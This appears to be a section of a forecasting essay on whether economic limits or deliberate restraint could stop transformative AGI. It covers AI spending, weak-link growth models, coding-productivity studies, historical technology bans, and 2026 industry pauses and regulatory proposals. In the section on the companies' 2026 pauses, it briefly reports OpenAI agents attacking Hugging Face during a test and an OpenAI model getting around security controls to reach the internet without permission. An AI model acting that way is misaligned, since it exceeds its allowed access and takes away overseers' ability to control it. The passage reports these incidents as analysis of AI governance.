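Economics could prevent transformative AGI in two ways. Investors could give up before anyone has built AGI, or AGI could stay too expensive or too little used to be transformative. Judging these two possibilities requires different evidence. Investors are currently spending record sums, while many of the companies that buy AI see no effect on their profits.

### Spending and revenue

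Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on data centres. That was 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion.

AI developers earn much less than this, and their figures are less certain. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gave a much higher figure for September 2026, but relied on unnamed sources. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on a single unnamed source. None of these figures is audited, and all are annualised, meaning that a recent period's sales are scaled up to a year. They therefore include a full year of revenue even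 from customers who cancel the next month.

If both 2026 reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four giants planned to spend. This comparison doesn't measure profit or loss, because the giants also use their data centres for other businesses and the buildings will last for decades. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn goes to the giants as rent for computers, so adding the two groups' revenue together would count some of the money twice.

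OpenAI still needs outside money. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it was seeking at least $30 billion. The industry's future needs depend mostly on how long spending keeps accelerating. If the four giants' spending went on growing by 77% a year, then in 2029 they would need

$725 billion × 1.77³ ≈ $4 trillion

They couldn't pay that out of their current profits, which supports the argument in *Slowdown After 2028* that spending can't keep growing this fast unless AI becomes a huge commercial success. A slowdown could be gradual, but investors might also pull out all at once if the growth they paid for doesn't come.

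### After a crash

AI funding has collapsed before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report on AI research for a British research council, and Britain cut most of its support. The US military's research agency cut its funding at about the same time. Funding recovered around 1980 with "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computers. The market for these programs collapsed in the late 1980s, partly because cheap ordinary computers began to outperform the specialised machines that companies had bought to run them.

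Research continued through both slumps. In 1989, LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a kind of network that companies later used for speech recognition and translation. The slumps probably delayed the field by some years, though perhaps not many, because these methods needed much faster computers to become really useful, and other industries were paying for those anyway.

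A crash in AI spending could do more damage now than in the past. Data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). If AI companies stopped buying, chipmakers would lose much of the money that pays for better chips. A professor with a small grant also can't train a leading model today, whereas LeCun's group more or less could in 1989.

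Still, a crash would leave behind the chips, the published methods and the people who know how to use them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of today's budget could afford today's computation after about 3.3 halvings, or eight years. If the crash halved the pace of hardware progress, the wait would be nearly seventeen years. A delay that long could make a forecast for 2043 wrong, but it wouldn't stop AGI from being built later.

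A loss of funding would prevent AGI permanently only if every rich company and every government kept ignoring it, even as it became cheaper to try. The chance of that is surely well below 1%, unless AGI is impossible for one of the other reasons.

### How manual tasks limit output

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy soon, mainly because work consists of tasks that depend on one another. For example, a restaurant with free dishwashing and bookkeeping can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can make.

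In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls such tasks "weak links". He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

Economists describe this with an *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes. Let xᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done. Total output Y is then

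Y = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = average of 1/xᵢ

Suppose that workers at first do one unit of every task, so Y = 1. Then AI makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, so that 1/x is zero for each of them. If the workers who used to do those tasks don't take up other work, there is still one unit of each remaining task:

1/Y = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so Y = 2

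If they all move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people do each one:

1/Y = ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼, so Y = 4

If AI could do half of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts, output would only double if workers stayed in their current tasks, and would quadruple if they all moved to the other half. That would be an enormous change by historical standards, but even free AI couldn't raise output further until it took over some of the remaining tasks.

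Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of this kind in which automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. When they assumed that AI continues the broad pattern of US automation since 1950, annual growth reached only 2.5% by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until about 2060, after machines had taken over the last weak links.

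These results are preliminary, and one input is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's forecast of slow growth, arguing that it comes almost entirely from assuming a very low elasticity, 0.2, and that this assumption stops mattering once AI can do the difficult tasks too.

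*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the gap between the two camps' forecasts to weak links. Both sides could accept the equation above, but they disagree about how long some tasks will stay manual, which growth theory can't determine.

### What happens when programmers use AI

Programming is the best place to look for weak links, since programmers adopted AI early and their software records each step of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared how their output changed afterwards. They chose the comparison developers from the previous year because developers without a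 recorded tool might be using one privately.

| Output | Increase with all AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 30% |

The gain from AI shrinks at each step towards a usable product. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, even lower than in the example above. With that value, making half of all tasks free would raise output by 26% if the workers who did those tasks stayed in them, and about 2.5-fold if they moved to the remaining tasks.

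They also looked for the extra software in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of them in their first three months didn't. The additional apps might be bad, or customers might need longer to find them. The study doesn't establish which, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where nobody has to find customers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's internal records. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusts for general trends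 using colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, but only by the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with experience. The study's main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, after removing the effects of anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% to 18%, and one of these was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so the results are better read as an upper bound than as typical of the industry.

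Code review became the bottleneck because pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure is crude and could miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

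This is good evidence that weak links exist, but also that companies try to fix them. Demirer and colleagues measured the elasticity for work as companies organise it now. A firm that has had years to redesign its work around AI might depend much less on the same human steps.

### Adoption across the economy

Outside programming, AI adoption is more widespread than intensive. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on one question in the US Census Bureau's business survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would take more than eleven years for 90% of firms to use AI, and a firm counts as a user even if AI does only a very small part of its work.

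*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which makes it hard to believe that AI is already replacing workers across most companies. AI may still have achieved something during the year, because the effect may have grown within that 37%, and competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit.

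In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect this sort of gradual change to continue. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took time to spread. They separate three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people change how they work to use them. A new model can arrive in months, but hospitals and banks can't reorganise that quickly, and they have good reason to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

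Electricity is a good precedent. The historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little from it for decades. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work.

In a later post, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects. The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a motor couldn't redesign the factory, whereas an AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could plan a company's reorganisation, write the software for it and train the staff. However, it still couldn't make a hospital's lawyers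 accept the risk or patients trust it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, transformative AGI could arrive decades after AGI, because its definition requires wide use. That delay matters a great deal for a forecast with a date, but their argument gives no reason to think that AI which does the same work for less money would stay unused forever, and factories did eventually adopt electricity.

### Objections to explosive growth

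Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They argue that human labour is the one major input to production that companies can't increase just by reinvesting their profits, as they can with machines. If AI can replace workers, companies can reinvest in labour too, and the additional output pays for still more of it.

Their simplest model assumes no technological progress. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure, they put the cost of one AI worker at about $15,000. An economy that invests about a fifth of its output would then grow by more than 30% a year. But if the software needs ten times as much computation, each AI worker costs $150,000, and the same equation requires people to invest their entire output and consume nothing. The result is therefore very sensitive to numbers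 that nobody knows well. Falling hardware prices would lower the cost of each worker, but the model leaves out the cost of robots.

They then review nine objections and give each a rough chance of blocking explosive growth. The last column below is a separate judgment about whether the same obstacle would stop transformative AGI.

| Objection | Chance it blocks explosive growth | Would it stop transformative AGI? |
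|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | While it lasts |
| Shortages of land, energy or other inputs | 10–33% | Only if AI then costs more than people |
| Slow automation of difficult tasks | 10–33% | It would delay it |
| AI too unreliable or unsafe to deploy | 10–33% | Until someone solves the problem |
| Growth that statistics fail to record | 10–33% | No |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% | No |
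| Preference for human work | 1–10% | Possibly, if it covers enough jobs |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% | No |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | No |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeds would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher estimate, a 33% to 66% chance of explosive growth this century if AGI is built this century, because they think that if one objection fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For example, if intelligence turns out to be less useful than expected, automation will be slower and governments will give up less by regulating AI, but if it turns out to be very useful, people will find ways around most shortages.

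These judgments date from 2023, and they concern explosive growth, which transformative AGI doesn't require. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work at the same cost as human workers and output grew by 5% a year would have transformative AGI, although it would count as a failure in the last table's middle column. Doubt about explosive growth is therefore not in itself a reason to reject transformative AGI.

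### Why slow adoption now is weak evidence about AGI

Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, the automated tasks become free, and workers move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that people still do.

| Share still manual | Growth in output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 90% | 1.2-fold in 10 years | 2% |
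| From 50% to 40% | 1.6-fold in 10 years | 5% |
| From 20% to 10% | 4-fold in 10 years | 15% |
| From 10% to 5% | 4-fold in 5 years | 32% |

Automation proceeds at the same speed in every row, but growth is unremarkable for decades and then very fast. So the ordinary economic statistics of 2026 are about what we should expect whether or not AI eventually takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model behaves similarly, so their slow forecast and the explosive one are hard to tell apart today.

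The field studies are also weak evidence because they measure AI that writes code but leaves people to decide what to build, check some of the code and find customers. A system that met the full definition could do those jobs too, and a company could hire it much as it hires a person, without first reorganizing its work around a tool that does only part of a job. The disappointing number of releases is therefore evidence that today's AI isn't AGI.

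If companies refuse to use AI for tasks it does well and cheaply, because of liability or habit, we should expect some of the same refusals later. Disappointing returns could also cause investment to crash, which would delay AGI itself. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but it gives little reason to think transformative AGI will never be built.

### AGI that never pays

Permanent failure would require people to stay cheaper or more desirable than machines for a large share of work, in every country, for good. Robots are one possible cause. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot system of the kind that does spot welding. If such a machine worked 6,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost

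$100,000 / 30,000 hours ≈ $3.30 an hour

before power, repairs and the computer that controls it. A robot nimble enough to fix a sink will cost more, but the price of the metal and motors doesn't look like a permanent barrier.

Customers might also insist that people do some of the work. Chess programs beat every human player, yet audiences still pay to watch humans play. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would value 5% to 10% of current tasks only if a human did them. AI that did all the other tasks might still barely qualify as doing "nearly all" of them.

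This creates a problem for the definition. As automated tasks become free, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In the example with half the tasks automated, all spending goes to the half that humans still do. Someone who measured AI's share of valuable work by current spending could conclude that AI did almost nothing, even in an economy where it made most of the goods. A fair test would have to use the list of tasks people did before AI arrived.

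The chance of a permanent failure of this kind is perhaps 1%, excluding failures caused by laws or by the hardware costs already counted. Most of that 1% is the possibility that people will want far more human teachers, nurses and carers than Erdil and Besiroglu assume, and will keep paying for them however good the machines become.

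## Historical cases of restraint and current attempts to slow AI

People could decide not to build AGI even if it is possible and would pay for itself. Governments have refused useful technologies before, and in autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies asked for laws that would slow their own work. But a restriction would have to be permanent to keep AGI from ever being built.

### How often people refuse a technology

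The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and didn't. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* requires that someone could have expected substantial value from the technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, and then investigate the promising ones.

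This method collects cases of restraint but leaves out technologies that people feared and built anyway. The collection therefore shows that restraint happens, but not how often.

*Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering to cool the planet. It also lists eleven plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including biological weapons and human genetic engineering.

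Geoengineering shows how suddenly restraint can weaken. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits for about a thousandth of that amount, but for decades climate scientists treated research on it as taboo. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. Nobody has yet deployed it on a large scale.

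AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its cases is that the people who held back may not have been very tempted. For example, if a country builds reactors, the cleaner air benefits millions of people slightly, but the company that built the reactors can't charge them for it.

### Reproductive cloning and nuclear power

Human reproductive cloning isn't on AI Impacts' list, but the bans on it are among the most successful so far. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only live lamb from 277 attempts. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March 1997, within months of the announcement. The Council of Europe adopted a protocol against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids it, though several states have banned it.

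Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced a verified human clone. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered any evidence. The ban has required little sacrifice, since few people want a clone and infertile couples have other options. Animal cloning has improved, however. Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, and pet owners can pay about $50,000 for a copy of a dog. Cloning a person is therefore probably more feasible than it was in 1997.

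A similar taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. He showed that a small team could break the taboo, but no embryo-editing industry followed.

Refusing nuclear power has cost far more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how the United States almost stopped building reactors without banning them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Companies stopped beginning new reactors in 1978, and have since begun and completed only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction started in 2013.

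To estimate the cost of this, AI Impacts supposes that new reactors replace coal for a fifth of US electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. With lighter regulation, nuclear electricity might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, and coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour through air pollution, so the yearly losses are

800 million × $20 = $16 billion

800 × 25 = 20,000 lives

If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save about 2,000 lives but hardly any money. The financial estimate also depends on American builders cutting their costs by about three-quarters, to South Korean levels.

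In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens planned a slow exit from nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government reversed that plan, but the Fukushima accident in 2011 led her to close the reactors after all, the last of them in April 2023. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, when 94% voted against it. France, by contrast, gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors and sells some of it to Italy.

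Some countries are now reversing their restraint on nuclear power. Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut after Fukushima, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. AI companies need so much electricity that they have become important customers for nuclear power. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* reports that Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted Three Mile Island, the site of America's best-known nuclear accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes deals between technology companies and startups developing small reactors. Still, AEI counts more than 80 reactors under construction worldwide and none in the United States.

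### Supersonic airliners and biological weapons

In 1964 the US government sent supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for months to find out whether residents could tolerate sonic booms. About a quarter said they couldn't. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion on it, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

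The ban still allowed supersonic flights over the ocean, and Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003 in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. But only 14 of the aircraft entered service, because they burned a lot of fuel and few people could afford the tickets. High costs probably limited supersonic travel as much as the law did. The overland ban had been in place for 52 years when President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

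States had a similarly weak reason to keep biological weapons, at least if they already had nuclear ones. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975. Nearly every country has joined. But the treaty has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

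The convention failed to stop the second most powerful country in the world from building the weapons it banned, though no country has openly used them in war since. The difference between building and open use matters for AGI, which has to be widely used to be transformative. A secret laboratory could build AGI in violation of a treaty, but it couldn't staff the world's shops and hospitals with it unnoticed.

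In all four cases, people had a tolerable substitute: IVF, gas and coal, ordinary jets, or nuclear weapons. The substitute for transformative AGI is human labour, which has been adequate so far. But a country that relied on it would have to compete with any country whose AI supplied far more labour at a lower price. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than nuclear companies could, so they would have more reason to resist a ban.

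None of these bans is much more than fifty years old. The best-known longer case is probably Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers restricted gun-making to a few workshops for over two centuries. But the country was peaceful and largely closed, and its rulers began to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853.

### The companies' pauses in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to be able to gain time if AI starts to improve faster than people can control it, but they don't call for a ban or an immediate slowdown. They want governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

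The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended external cyber evaluations and some riskier training for several weeks.

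In September an OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic followed on November 30 with a delay that no incident had prompted. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. It will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to help build better ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continue, making up part of the lost time, but that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough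 by January.

These pauses cost the companies money, so they are better evidence of concern than a signed statement. But they last weeks, and each company can end its own pause at any time.

### Calls for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

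NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises three steps that Amodei proposed. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on limits, with exemptions from competition law where necessary. Governments would then seek agreements with other countries, above all China, that account for the risk of secret cheating.

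Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed to competition, profits and Trump's opposition as obstacles. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November and raised $81.3 billion, so it now also has public shareholders who expect growth.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require audits and limit the speed of development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

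The waiting period alone would cause little delay. If transformative AGI is ten generations of models away, waiting 90 days for each generation would add about two and a half years, and developers could do other useful work in the meantime. Anthropic's own 14 days would add less than five months. Regulators could cause a much longer delay if they kept using their power to block training.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies get rules that hurt their rivals. He argues that giant companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits but the makers of small specialised models can't. This is a fair objection to a badly drafted law, but lawmakers could exempt small models. That exemption would be disputed too, because safety campaigners worry about small models that anyone can download and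 modify.

OpenAI published the other proposal that day, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control over the future. No leading laboratory has come closer to accepting permanent prevention.

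### What governments have done

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (AP, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

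The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days later he set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on risks and opportunities in early February 2027. By the start of December, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

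His government can nevertheless restrict AI quickly. On June 12 it used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive limited who could use the models but did nothing to stop Anthropic from developing better ones.

The United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" after Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in September (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the new hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't limit what either country may build, but the two governments would need a channel like it before they could negotiate a limit.

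Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI at its summit in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he acted on a letter from the country's AI Security Institute, which said it had found no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. Nobody has written the compact yet, and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit.

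### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act before another warning incident in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents a ban as the way to prevent human extinction. When world leaders called at the United Nations in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026). The institute had organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, whose signatories asked for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

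That condition makes even the prohibition a delay, though one that might never end. The proposals differ as follows.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Effect on transformative AGI |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Little or none |
| Amodei's law | Training, release, and the use of new models to build others | Delay |
| OpenAI's limits | How far AI may surpass people | Delay at most |
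| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence, until it is safe and popular | Delay of unknown length |
| ControlAI's ban | Superintelligence | Prevention only if the ban is permanent and also covers AGI |

The last row matters because superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, which transformative AGI doesn't have to be. A world could permanently ban superintelligence and still use transformative AGI to run its factories, hospitals and law firms. But it might be hard to allow transformative AGI without risking superintelligence, since a million AI systems doing competent AI research could probably build something better than themselves. A cautious ban would therefore have to halt development well short of human-level AI, which would mean giving up far more money.

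### Why a ban gets harder to hold

A ban on large training runs is easiest to enforce while they need a huge data centre, but the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling as researchers improve their methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold fall each year. At exactly threefold, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take

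10²⁶ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

in ten years. The first figure is about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. At 40% of its top speed in eight-bit arithmetic, a single H100 could perform the second in about 25 days. An inspector who can find a gigawatt data centre from a satellite photograph can't find one chip in a basement.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, and the two ends of that range lead to vastly different results after ten years.

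| Halving time | Computation needed after 10 years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 hours |
| 8 months | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 weeks |
| 14 months | 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 years |

Even in the last row, a hundred chips could finish in about five weeks.

There are good reasons to think a ban would face something closer to the slow case. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with model size, so small models had improved much more slowly. Someone training a model in a basement would miss much of the benefit. Researchers also find better methods by running many experiments on many chips, and a serious ban would stop those experiments. AI Impacts saw a similar effect in nuclear power, where builders who weren't allowed to build plants didn't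 learn to build them more cheaply.

The calculation also starts from an ability that somebody has already achieved, whereas nobody knows how much computation the first transformative AGI would take. If it needs 10³⁰ FLOP, ten years of threefold annual improvement would lower the requirement only to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would still take a large and conspicuous project. A smuggled model also can't transform an economy on one chip. Even at Carlsmith's central estimate, doing one person's work takes about one H100, so replacing a hundred million workers would take roughly a hundred million chips.

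For these reasons, the most serious threat to a lasting ban is a government that openly allows AGI. As the technology gets cheaper, more governments could afford to do this, and it takes only one large country to end the ban for everyone.

### How restraint could get stronger

Enforcement could improve too. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of those chips. If both stopped supplying AI developers, the stock of usable chips would shrink as old ones wore out. This bottleneck is much tighter than any for pathogens, which can be grown in an ordinary laboratory. But China is trying to build its own machines, and other countries could learn to do so over several decades.

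Public opinion could turn quickly after an accident. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident ended nuclear power in Germany. Opponents of nuclear power still cite it, just as critics of risky medical trials cite scandals from the last century. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, with even odds that, if it happens, it happens by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance by 2035:

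0.62 × 0.5 ≈ 31%

An accident wouldn't necessarily lead to a ban. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses and essays, but no American law within four months. People who already depend on a technology may also prefer to fix it than ban it, as they did with passenger aircraft.

A government could use existing AI systems to enforce limits on AI development, by watching chip sales, electricity use and research papers more closely than any human agency could. People might not tolerate that much surveillance, or might tolerate it only for a while.

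### A pause and a ban that never ends

A pause of some kind is quite likely. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. One blocked release would barely delay transformative AGI, so these figures are upper limits for anything more serious. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 70% chance that regulation wouldn't derail transformative AGI by 2043, which implies a 30% chance that regulation would delay it past that date. A 30% to 50% chance seems reasonable for a compulsory slowdown of at least a year at some point before transformative AGI.

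Permanence is much harder to achieve. Let q be the chance that a ban fails in any given year. If q stays the same, the chance that the ban survives n years is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The historical cases give a crude estimate of q, the annual chance that a ban fails. The bans on cloning, Italian nuclear power, overland supersonic flight and biological weapons have stood for about 170 years in total. Counting Trump's order and the Soviet programme as failures gives 2/170, or about 1% a year. The failure rate for bans in general is probably higher, because these are famous bans that lasted. Even at 1% a year, a ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

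A ban can last forever only if q, the yearly chance that it fails, falls towards zero fast enough that the yearly chances add up to a finite total. If q starts at 2% and halves every twenty years, because enforcement improves and people come to see building AGI as unthinkable, the ban has about a 55% chance of never failing. If q stays at 2%, the ban has only a 13% chance of lasting a century, and cheaper training would raise q.

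How likely is the favourable pattern? No ban has lasted long enough to show it clearly, but the taboo on human cloning is at least a candidate. A reader might give 20% to governments ever agreeing on a worldwide ban that covers AGI before someone builds it, 20% to the ban then strengthening in this way, and 55% to its lasting if it does:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.55 ≈ 2%

So a compulsory pause is perhaps fifteen to twenty-five times as likely as a permanent ban. Events could change the first figure in the calculation more than the others. If a disaster in the next few years persuaded both the US and Chinese governments to stop, that figure might rise to 60% or more, and the result to about 7%.

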